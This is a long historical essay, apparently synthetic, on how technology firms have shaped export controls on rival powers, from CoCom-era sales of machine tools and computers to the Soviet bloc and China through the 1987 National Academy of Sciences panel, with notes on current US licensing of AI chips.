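# How Technology Firms Have Shaped Export Controls Against Rival Powers, from CoCom to AI Chips

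## How export controls work and where firms can influence them

An export control is a legal rule that forbids selling a listed product or technology to certain buyers without government permission, called an export licence. Most disputes concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, a computer that runs a bank's accounts can also help design a missile. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist states through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Today the most contested American controls mainly target China and cover advanced chips for artificial intelligence and the machines that make them.

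Private firms make most of this technology, and officials depend on them to learn what a machine can do, who else sells it and what a ban would cost. These firms have a financial stake in the outcome, whether they ask for tighter or looser rules.

### Lists, thresholds and licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers U.S. export rules for dual-use goods. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021). The act requires Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security. The control list describes goods by their technical characteristics. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

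Many entries on a control list set a control threshold, the measured performance above which a product needs a licence. For AI chips, the measure combines the speed of a chip's operations with their bit length. A product just above the threshold needs a licence even though it may differ little, to a customer, from one just below. Officials can open or close a market for a whole product line by changing the threshold, without a new act of Congress.

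A licence requirement can allow a lot of trade or very little. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16. The bureau published that comparison to make its new leadership look good, but the difference still shows how much depends on licensing policy.

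### One application through the US system

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a controlled machine to a factory in China. It files an application, and the government may not charge a fee for it. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the review process. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS checks that the firm has classified the machine correctly, then decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list that includes missiles, terrorism and sanctions. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis, and one that makes no recommendation in that time counts as having no objection.

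If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder that President Clinton set up by executive order, *Administration of Export Controls* in the Federal Register (1995):

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days for a dissenting department to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 5 |
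| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| The White House | The President | No limit | None |

Together with the first 39 days, these steps add up to the 90 days the law allows for deciding a case or sending it to the President. Days don't count toward that limit while the firm answers questions, officials check the buyer, or the US government consults another government.

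The firm may present its case in person to the Operating Committee. After that, only departments can appeal to a higher level, so it helps a firm to have a department's support. Commerce chairs every committee in the process and has historically been the most likely ally. Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, described a Defense Department wary of relaxing controls and a Commerce Department more concerned with keeping industry competitive. If BIS intends to deny the application, the firm has 20 days to respond, and it can appeal within 45 days of a final denial.

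Reviews no longer keep to the timetable. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, as Transport Topics reported in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In 2025 it processed about 30,500, in an average of 62 days. Exporters reported much longer waits when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those surveyed, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days.

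Both accounts may be accurate. The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so pending cases do not raise it. The survey reached firms through three industry associations, two-thirds of the respondents were in semiconductors, and CSIS warned that aggrieved firms were more likely to respond.

Most of the increase in average license processing time between 2023 and 2025 came before the current administration took office in January 2025. BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) and a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published both compare 62 days in 2025 with 38 in 2023, a baseline that makes the slowdown look like the new administration's work. The council has a better case on the longest delays, as its members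 reported applications that had been pending for one to two years.

### CoCom

One country's export control does little if the buyer can get the same machine from another. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through CoCom to address this problem. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research arm of Congress, gives the fullest early account. Governments agreed on the framework in November 1949, and CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1989 it had 17 members: every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

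CoCom was not based on a treaty, and OTA doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. Members had no legal duty to obey its decisions, and each enforced them through its own laws. American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

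CoCom's members kept three lists. One covered munitions, one atomic energy, and the third, the industrial list, covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which divided goods into three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first grade at all. They could sell those in the second in limited quantities, and those in the third if they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

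Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous, so a single government could stop the others from adding an item or removing an outdated one. According to Lewis, members who thought an entry pointless tended to enforce it laxly. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, after the Korean War, and then settled at around 150.

A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item could file an exception request, which asked the other members to consent to that one sale. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests and approved nearly all of them. In 1977 they handled 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Yet the United States also filed close to half of all requests because, according to OTA, computers dominated the requests and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier.

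The United States was the only CoCom member that controlled re-exports, as Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. A French company that had bought a controlled American product needed a new licence from Washington to resell it abroad. American officials were also the slowest to answer exception requests, often missing the 18-day deadline. French officials suspected that Washington used such delays to help American competitors. OTA found no proof of this, and reported that Europeans increasingly blamed the delays on the cumbersome American review process.

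### Where a firm can act

A firm can try to shape the rule itself, especially the threshold. The law provides for technical advisory committees, where industry specialists advise the government on what a product does and whether a control on it can work. American officials drew on such committees when preparing their proposals for CoCom's list reviews. In 1989 a private-sector committee led by Boyd McKelvian of General Electric urged the government to loosen controls on telecommunications equipment, computers and machine tools, and the Bush administration adopted part of the advice in mid-1990.

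Firms can also comment publicly on a new rule, sometimes only once it is in force. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, with 60 days for comments. It already favoured some businesses, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempting US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. A firm that can explain its business to officials before publication therefore has an advantage over one that comments afterwards.

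Firms can also claim foreign availability, arguing that a control is pointless because the buyer can get a comparable product from another country. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires that the product come from a non-American source, that the buyer be able to obtain it, that its quality be comparable, and that the quantity be large enough to make the American control ineffective. Firms may submit rivals' catalogues, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness statements as evidence. If the Commerce Secretary agrees, the department removes the licence requirement or grants the firm its licence, unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds, in which case the President must negotiate with the supplying countries to close off the alternative source. The published procedure still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members,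 among the "controlled countries", so nobody has revised it thoroughly for decades. In recent disputes firms have mostly made the argument in public and to politicians.

Often a firm needs only a single licence, not a change to the rule, and persistence and connections help it get one. In the CSIS survey, 40% of respondents had hired consultants or lawyers to help them obtain licences. Several had engaged law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, an expense small firms can rarely afford.

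A firm can also change the product. One in five respondents was restructuring its operations to avoid certain control categories, and a chip designer can lawfully build a version that falls just below a threshold. This defeats the purpose of the rule if the weaker product still gives the buyer what the government wanted to withhold, and fulfils it if not.

Firms can also seek influence through Congress, which can write controls into law, remove them, or press BIS through hearings and letters. Congress often includes export measures in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, and it passed the 2018 reform act as part of one. Legislation can also address licensing procedure. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal to form new technical advisory committees.

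Finally, the head of a large company may speak directly to a minister or a president. Because the US President has the final say on licensing and can override a foreign availability finding, one conversation with the President can have more influence than months of technical submissions. Such access probably matters more when officials consult firms less through the ordinary channels. Powers (2026) observed in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce was engaging less with industry.

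### Why firms disagree

Firms have different interests in export controls. The seller of a controlled product loses revenue and may lose the customer permanently, while a foreign competitor can gain if its own government does not impose the same control. American executives told OTA in the 1970s that in such cases the communist buyer got the technology anyway and only the American sale was lost. In 2026, 88% of the CSIS respondents said foreign competitors made comparable products, though only 43% said those competitors faced no comparable controls. A firm whose competitors are not controlled can ask its government to drop the control or to make other countries adopt it. Both protect the firm's market share equally well, though the second sounds tougher on the rival power.

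Other firms have reasons to want a tighter rule. A blocked sale helps the buyer's competitors, because the buyer goes without the best equipment, and the seller's competitors, because their rival loses business. French officials complained that CoCom members vetoed one another's exports until their own industries had caught up. West German officials saw a benefit in this rivalry, since companies watched each other for illegal sales. Domestic customers may prefer that scarce goods stay at home, and they can cite the 2018 act, which requires officials to refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base.

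However, a firm that stands to gain from an export control has not necessarily influenced it. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a nuclear power plant that the West German company Kraftwerkunion planned to build at Kaliningrad in the Soviet Union. They said they were concerned about international inspection. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was protecting Westinghouse, an American reactor maker with a reported interest in the deal. But a CoCom veto would have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union later, and the US Office of Technology Assessment thought the suspicion might be entirely unfounded.

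### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a machine tool in the 1970s and an AI chip in 2026: what the firm wanted, how it acted, what rule resulted, and what strategic effect followed.

In November 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. American oil companies had a plausible interest in the embargo, because the pipeline might bring cheap Soviet oil to Western markets, and European governments suspected them of influencing it. But OTA cited no evidence that the companies had pressed for the embargo. West German manufacturers had to cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling similar pipe. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

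A government may adopt what a firm asked for but have other reasons for doing so, so the link between the second and third questions needs particular care. When Washington took up part of the McKelvian committee's advice in 1990, the Berlin Wall had already fallen and the allies were demanding a shorter list. The fourth question is usually the hardest, because answering it means estimating what the rival would have achieved without the sale, or without the ban.

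## Machine tools and computers sold to the Soviet bloc and China, 1968 to 1980

In 1961 the US Commerce Department revoked licences to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, because the bearings had military as well as civilian uses. In 1972 it licensed similar machines. By then relations between the two powers had eased under détente, and American companies hoped for new markets in the communist world. The fullest account of the reversal is *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, wrote from the case files of the departments involved. Commerce removed confidential business information before publication, so the account names no companies.

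### The ball-bearing grinders

The 1972 application was to export grinders, which finish metal parts to very fine tolerances. Everyone who reviewed it knew that the machines could, and probably would, relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. The interagency operating committee unanimously advised refusal, even though there was evidence that several foreign manufacturers offered comparable equipment and a recent attempt to bring such equipment under CoCom control had failed.

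The White House received this advice just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 but never adopted it. Some time after he returned, the government reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could get comparable machines elsewhere. This contradicted Nixon's stated trade policy, which ruled out that argument for any export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

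Commerce sent one technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders run side by side, talked at length with a senior official at the plant, and concluded without reservation that the machines were comparable. The American applicant and officials of the machine tool industry association had reached similar conclusions. On that basis Commerce asked the Defense Department to agree to the sale, and Defense withdrew its objection. The committee, which had unanimously refused the sale four months earlier, then approved it without much discussion.

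The technician may well have been right about the machines, but GAO found that Defense gave way without considering whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop supplying them. Switzerland was not a member of CoCom, so Washington would have had to approach it separately. The applicant's case depended on the Swiss machines remaining on sale, so it had no reason to suggest this. Commerce and Defense had good reason to ask, and doing so would have taken little effort.

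### Did the grinders make Soviet missiles more accurate?

Critics of détente later argued that the sale had improved Soviet nuclear missiles. In a typical example, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in her newsletter *Exporting U.S. Technology* that the Soviet Union had imported 164 American Centalign-B grinders, and that these were critical for making the miniature bearings in missile guidance systems. The mechanism is plausible because a ballistic missile steers by gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose quality depends heavily on small, fast, precise bearings.

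The best evidence on both sides comes from a 1982 CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The CIA judged that Western technology had almost certainly sped up a marked improvement in the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles. It also said that the American grinders had let Soviet industry make precision bearings in large volume sooner than if it had developed its own machines. But several other countries sold similar grinders with lower production rates, and just a few machines, American or foreign, would have supplied all the bearings the missile designers needed. Soviet factories could probably even have used their own grinders if they had been willing to discard an abnormally large share of the output.

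Soviet archives have since shown that the missiles were less accurate than the CIA believed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the missiles' performance from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land.

| Soviet multiple-warhead missiles | Development began | In service from | US estimate of error | Error in Soviet records |
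|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1969–1970 | 1974–1975 | About 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions | 1976 | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

Soviet designers began work on the first generation of missiles before Washington approved the sale of the grinders. The improved versions fit the critics' chronology better. Their error fell by almost half, and Russian accounts attribute most of the changes to the guidance system and to the stage that releases the warheads. Bearings made with the American machines could have contributed. However, the Soviet Union did not deploy missiles accurate to about 220 metres until 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

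The grinders therefore probably saved the Soviet Union time and reduced the number of bearings it wasted, but a refusal by the United States alone would have had little effect on Soviet missiles. If Switzerland and the other suppliers had also refused, the effect might have been greater.

### Kama River and the Polish chip plant

Officials accepted the foreign availability argument with even less checking for the Kama River truck plant, a huge Soviet project that Nixon had decided American industry could join. In 1972 an American toolmaker won licences to sell the plant five advanced milling machines. Three were numerically controlled, meaning coded instructions guided the cutting. They were the first machines under CoCom embargo that the United States licensed for the project. The toolmaker supplied a letter describing strong Swiss and West German competition, and its statement went into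 the committee's papers recommending approval. Officials conducted a technical review of the numerically controlled machines and found equivalents in Sweden, West Germany and Italy, but they visited no foreign factory and consulted no other toolmaker.

In 1975 another American firm obtained a licence for a large computer to run the Kama River plant's foundry, and it influenced the terms. A task force under the Defense Department had drawn up ten safeguards, including a company presence on the site for four or five years and reports on how the plant used the computer. The company refused to let its staff collect the information for the US government because it feared that the Soviet authorities would charge them with espionage. Officials agreed that a Kama River representative would send the monthly reports to the American embassy, with the company countersigning them. When GAO wanted to check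 whether the final licence contained all the safeguards, the Commerce Department could not find the licence.

These precautions were meant to keep the computer from being used for weapons research, but the CIA reported in 1982 that Soviet forces in Afghanistan and Eastern Europe were using large numbers of Kama trucks built to military specifications, from a plant that had absorbed more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment and technology.

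The United States could also influence sales by other countries. In March 1972 Nixon withdrew American objections in CoCom to other members' plans to supply Poland with technology for making integrated circuits, against the advice of the Defense and Commerce departments. It was the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc. American officials suspected that the foreign firm that won the contract would include American machines, but its papers listed types and quantities without brand names. An official of an American semiconductor company later reported seeing equipment in Poland that looked identical to American models except for the label, and a second industry source described American technology for making the masks that carry circuit patterns.

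Both informants came from an industry that had lost the order to a foreign supplier. But Polish officials themselves told a visiting American team that they had acquired some equipment illegally and would rather buy directly from American firms than secondhand at perhaps twice the price. Commerce's enforcement staff received the reports and took no action. According to a background paper in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), information from the trade had started more than half of the cases it reviewed.

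Officials could also miss a danger that nobody in industry pointed out to them. In 1970 Commerce licensed the export of five American seismic data processing systems to the Soviet Union. Their array processors, which speed up calculations on large sets of signals, could also help to find submarines. GAO found that officials at every level had overlooked this, although the trade had discussed it widely since 1968. Reviewers had given heavy weight to statements that similar equipment was available abroad.

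### Control Data in Eastern Europe

Control Data Corporation, an American supercomputer maker and rival of IBM, planned to turn Eastern Europe into a regional manufacturing base for computer peripherals such as disk drives, tape readers and printers, according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021).

Control Data called the first phase "limiting indigenous development". It would license communist governments to make its peripherals under agreements that restricted them from dealing with its competitors and discouraged them from designing and manufacturing their own. In the second phase, the factories would produce more than their home markets needed and sell the rest in the developing world. The sales would earn Eastern European governments the dollars they needed to pay Control Data. Chief executive William Norris recognised that the sales might also reach customers who did not want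 to buy from an American company.

The plan could be defended on strategic grounds, because a firm's wish to keep customers dependent can overlap with a government's wish to keep a rival behind. Some evidence suggests that access to Western computers did discourage Soviet design. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) traces the change to 1967, when Washington, under pressure from Western European allies, allowed licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government diverted resources from domestic computer research to acquiring and copying foreign models. Cappiello argues that this tied Soviet progress to Western innovation and helped widen the technology gap.

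But Control Data cannot take credit for that decision. The CIA also found that basing the Ryad series of computers on IBM's designs had saved the Soviet Union and its allies considerable time and labour and removed many of the risks of developing their own. The Soviet Union also kept investing. Time reported that it had spent $10 billion on its computer industry between 1970 and 1975 but remained three to ten years behind the United States.

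Control Data's joint venture in Romania failed commercially. The Romanian government cared less about exporting printers than about a relationship that might one day bring it a supercomputer for oil exploration, a sale the U.S. government would not support. A later newspaper profile of Norris called the venture successful, but the State Department, which had less reason to praise it, reported in 1977 that it was losing money and had high costs and no effective marketing.

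Policy had recently shifted somewhat in the computer makers' favor. In March 1974 Nixon approved National Security Decision Memorandum 247, which is reproduced in the CIA file. It raised the maximum processing rate at which a computer could qualify for a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. The buyer had to promise peaceful use and allow access, and the seller had to visit the machine every month, or every quarter if it was less powerful. The memorandum also freed most electromechanical peripherals from control, but it kept tight restrictions on transferring the know-how for making computers, which Control Data's factories required.

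Donald Rumsfeld became Defense Secretary in November 1975 and took a harder line on the Soviet Union. In March 1976, Deputy Secretary William Clements invited Norris to a closed meeting at the Pentagon and asked for his candid views. Norris prepared a note complaining that Defense paid too little attention to export administration. He wrote that its "inconsistent" reviews of applications to sell computer technology to Central and Eastern Europe were creating an "unhealthy" and "adversarial" relationship with industry. Norris was a seller with a large stake in the outcome, but his request for predictable rules was fair, even though the change that followed was not the one he wanted.

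### The Cyber 76 and the Export Administration Act of 1979

The Soviet Union had been trying for three years to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million Control Data computer, for a UN-sponsored weather-forecasting programme. Control Data offered to have its own technicians run the machine and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Defense scientists were unconvinced. An earlier model, the Cyber 74, was helping American agencies interpret satellite data, break codes and track Russian submarines.

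President Carter at first favoured the sale. Phyllis Schlafly's *Computer Technology* credits Representative Robert Dornan and the writer Miles Costick with persuading 309 members of Congress to ask him to stop it. Carter had second thoughts, and in 1977 Commerce refused the licence. It is unclear whether the members' letter or the Pentagon's alarm influenced the decision more. The company had been able to negotiate over safeguards with officials, but it could do little about a political campaign of that size.

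Two years later the law also became less favorable to Control Data. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the foreign availability test but, in Phenomenal World's reading, shifted the review of applications away from a technology's intended use and its availability elsewhere, and towards its potential strategic uses. Defense had argued for this approach. A promise to use a disk-drive factory for civilian purposes would count for less if the know-how could serve a military purpose, and Control Data's applications to transfer disk-drive technology came under closer scrutiny.

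The Defense Department was compiling a list of militarily critical technologies to guide licensing decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) warned that technology changed too fast for any list to settle those decisions. It recommended screening all applications quickly and looking more closely at those that raised a specific concern. This would have shortened the queue for exporters of harmless goods.

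The same report rejected the claim of many American firms that export controls were a serious barrier to Eastern trade. It found that the main obstacle was a shortage of hard currency, because communist countries sold too little in the West to pay for imports. West Germany and France had eased that shortage with about $7 billion in official export credits in 1977, compared with $945 million from the United States. The office made an exception for industries such as computers, to which communist buyers gave priority. Its scepticism about the general complaint is more persuasive because a Control Data executive, Henry Forrest, sat on its advisory panel.

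The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended Control Data's remaining hopes for Soviet business. Norris told the Los Angeles Times, in *Computer Pioneer Hopes to Blaze Trail to Soviets*, that the company had been ready to sign a large agreement to sell and manufacture computers, peripherals and software there. Public opinion and the refusal of licences stopped the deal, and Norris estimated the lost computer sales at about $1 billion.

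The loss was real, but its size is uncertain because that figure is a seller's recollection of an unsigned deal. It is close to Control Data's entire 1976 revenue of $1.21 billion, and total US goods exports to the Soviet Union were only $1.25 billion in 1986. A deal spread over many years might have reached $1 billion, but the Soviet Union would have needed hard currency to pay for it.

### Competing for the Chinese market

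China offered Western companies a new market just as the United States was opening relations with it. In *Computers for China*, Gong (2025) uses archives in several countries to show how these companies competed for orders while their governments cooperated in CoCom to loosen the rules that hindered all their sales.

At the end of the 1960s, CoCom's rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. CoCom had dropped an earlier "China differential" in 1957 but then introduced a new one, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Japan told Washington in October 1968 that it would not accept tighter controls on computers for China. The next month Britain, which had traded with China through Hong Kong since the 1950s, proposed easing controls on computers that were not intended for weapons or space work. The British government was paying about half the cost of private research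 into high-performance computers and wanted markets for them. The American delegation replied that no computer on the embargo list should go to China.

Companies also looked for other ways to sell to China. In 1972 a Japanese computer firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take computers to Beijing as souvenirs. The government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it. That same year, French sellers bypassed CoCom by using a Swiss subsidiary to supply China with an optical instrument for tracking missiles.

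American officials came to see the differential as a handicap for American industry. In March 1972 the State Department observed that it hurt the United States more than its allies, because the embargo covered the more advanced American products but not less sophisticated foreign ones. Nixon's 1974 memorandum ended the American differential on computers. By March 1975 CoCom had dropped 41 of the 42 items from its own differential, leaving only computers.

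In February 1975 the American firm Burroughs proposed to sell China its B-7700, arguing that the machine was no more powerful than computers already sold to the Soviet Union, but the US government refused the licence in September. The B-7700 had many possible uses, so Washington wanted strict on-site safeguards, which China would not accept. Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping complained about the restrictions to President Ford that December. Ford replied that the United States was anxious to help with computers, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested that China ask firms such as Burroughs which models could win approval.

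Control Data did better with the Cyber 172, a similarly sophisticated machine that China wanted for a narrower purpose, processing seismic data to search for offshore oil. Control Data's French and Canadian subsidiaries bid against each other for the order. The French subsidiary won a joint contract worth $6.7 million with a French oil-survey company in 1974, and the French government pressed Washington for a decision. China would not sign the usual statement about the computer's final user, so the State Department accepted a letter containing most of the same information instead. When Commerce set harsher conditions in March 1976, Control Data proposed a service agreement that would place a technician on site for 18 months and possibly allow later visits. China agreed in principle but did not grant the technician unrestricted access.

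In October 1976 the White House approved the sale as an exception to its own rules. According to the memorandum in the CIA file, the terms did not include the required safeguards or meet the requirement to treat China and the Soviet Union identically. The stated reasons for the exception were that the Secretary of State thought the sale served foreign policy and that Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld had concluded that, under the attached conditions, it would not add significantly to China's military potential. Norris had criticised Rumsfeld's department seven months earlier. Mao Zedong had died in September, and officials described the sale as a gesture of support for the new leadership. The computer reached China three years later.

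In April 1978 China's trade ministry planned to buy American technology by "fully exploiting the conflict between the US government and US businesspeople". China could also benefit from rivalry among the allies, although that rivalry sometimes delayed sales. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that it should make the request itself, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary assembled the machine. West Germany agreed with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan applied for the same computer, and CoCom approved it. IBM did not ship it until March 1980.

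Governments also considered their own sales prospects when they judged each other's proposed exports. Japan reluctantly consented to a West German request to sell Siemens 7.760-K computers to Chinese universities because it saw no compelling reason to refuse. But another CoCom member blocked an American sale of a laser with welding equipment for a Moscow car plant because the United States had recently objected to that member's application to sell the same type of equipment there.

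In August 1979, as US relations with Moscow worsened, Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several kinds of advanced technology. In October the Defense Department revised its guidelines so that it could approve sophisticated computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. A computer centre in eastern China acquired two IBM 3032 machines worth $15 million. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed this "China tilt" to CoCom, and the other members broadly agreed. France used the discussion to seek approval for three pending sales of its own. In May 1982 Japan and the United States agreed to let China have the Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033. According to Gong, both computers were powerful enough to assist nuclear development.

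Gong presents strong evidence that commercial competition weakened the restrictions on China. Competition also eased disputes among the allies, because each government could expect orders if they all relaxed the controls together. But Washington made its largest concessions after its view of the Soviet threat changed. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended Control Data's agreement with the Soviet Union, but it helped IBM and its competitors in China.

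### What firms added to détente

An American manufacturer's attempt to sell 311 gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle plants shows most clearly how far presidential policy could override a company's case. CoCom did not restrict the machines, other countries could supply equivalents, and the interagency committee, including its Defense representative, supported the sale. Nixon still turned it down three times while the administration debated what it might get in return. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking for Soviet help in improving conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam, while the Defense Secretary held out for a specific concession. Nixon finally approved the sale in May 1971. GAO could not find the reason, but the company's argument that foreign competitors could supply the machines had been available all along.

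The sales of the grinders and the Kama River machines probably depended on détente in the same way. Nixon had favoured using trade as a tool of policy towards Moscow, and licensing officials knew it. The applicants' evidence of foreign competition gave those officials a reason to approve what the White House already wanted, or at least to stop objecting. The same evidence had failed to win the gear-cutting licences without détente. Détente might still have produced some of the sales if the applicants had lacked that evidence, but Defense could have resisted them more easily.

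Companies had a clearer influence on the terms, as a case near the end of the period shows. An American firm filed three applications to sell the Soviet Union technology for making and applying protective metal coatings. Defense recommended refusing all three because the US Air Force used the firm's products in many of its gas turbine engines and the Soviet Union could divert the technology to military engines. Commerce had already told the company that two of the applications would probably succeed, and it persuaded Defense to reconsider those. The company then asked to meet Defense officials about the third, which was the most sensitive. GAO understood such meetings to be quite uncommon.

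There the officials heard that the Soviet buyer would not accept the package without the most sensitive data, and that many foreign sources could supply the methods for applying the coatings. Defense dropped its objections on condition that the company limit what it demonstrated, but GAO judged this compromise unenforceable. Commerce issued the licences in mid-1978 without naming the final user, although its own regulations required it to do so. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the government revoked the licences based on essentially the same information it had used to approve them. The company had already handed over all the technical data.

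## The Toshiba affair and the industry's case against controls, 1987 to 1988

The United States tightened its export controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration tightened them further. American companies had mostly argued for particular sales in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s they were arguing that the control system as a whole was reducing the country's exports and jobs.

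Two events in 1987 put opposing pressures on export control policy. In January a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, published an estimate that controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985. In March American newspapers began to report that Japanese and Norwegian companies had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making submarine propellers.

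### What exporters complained of

Exporters' favourite example was the Siberian gas pipeline. In 1982 President Reagan restricted sales of equipment for the pipeline in response to the crisis in Poland. Caterpillar had a contract to supply 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million. According to *Export Control Policy* (Hirsch 1987), Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of what it lost. Some of that fall may have come before the sanctions. But the American restrictions did take business from Caterpillar, and they failed to stop the supply, because British and Italian companies kept shipping the Soviet Union equipment they made under licence from General Electric.

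Most complaints were about ordinary licensing. Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in fiscal 1981 to 122,606 in fiscal 1985, partly because stricter enforcement had alerted small exporters to the rules. The Academy panel surveyed 170 companies, and 52% reported losing sales in the previous year mainly because of controls. Those companies stood to gain from looser rules, and few exporters kept records of lost sales.

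Commerce Department records are better evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* describes a sample of about 1,600 applications that the panel's consultants drew from them. Nine in ten were for exports to non-communist countries, and a third of those covered goods that CoCom members could sell even to the Soviet bloc without asking one another. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

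One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but its microprocessor and disk drives were. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet bloc customers.

### Who sat on the panel and what it recommended

Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff and director of the National Security Agency, chaired the panel. Its 21 members included Melvin Laird, Nixon's former Defense Secretary, and Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. About half the members worked for companies, among them Hewlett-Packard, General Electric and the engineering company TRW. The National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) lists the Defense and Commerce departments among the study's sponsors, along with General Electric,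 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the American Electronics Association.

Some members had a direct stake in the subject. Herbert Dwight, who ran the laser manufacturer Spectra-Physics, told the MRS Bulletin (*NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*, 1987) that his company had lost a multimillion-dollar Chinese order because its licence took more than a year, while French competitors got theirs in a fraction of the time.

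The National Academy of Sciences panel accepted that the West needed export controls. It wanted the United States to concentrate on goods that all CoCom members agreed to restrict, and to act alone only in the few fields, such as supercomputers, where it had no serious competitor. It also wanted agreements under which countries outside CoCom would restrict the same goods, and it recommended that Washington consider dropping its controls on re-exports. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would again lead licensing. The Defense Department would advise on which technologies mattered but lose what the panel called its "de facto veto".

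### How Finan reached $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs

The panel commissioned its cost estimate from William Finan, an economic consultant. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* began with the value of the trade that needed licences. Exports in five high-technology categories came to $42.5 billion in 1982. Finan raised that to $51 billion for inflation and growth up to 1985, then to $62 billion to include other licensed goods.

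Finan next estimated what share of sales American firms were losing. He based the estimate on one product group, analytic instruments, because the rules for them had changed twice in a short time. In April 1984 Commerce removed licence requirements from about half the instrument categories, and eight months later it reimposed many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7% above their expected level after the controls were lifted and fell 12% below it after they were reimposed. Finan chose 10% as the middle of that range.

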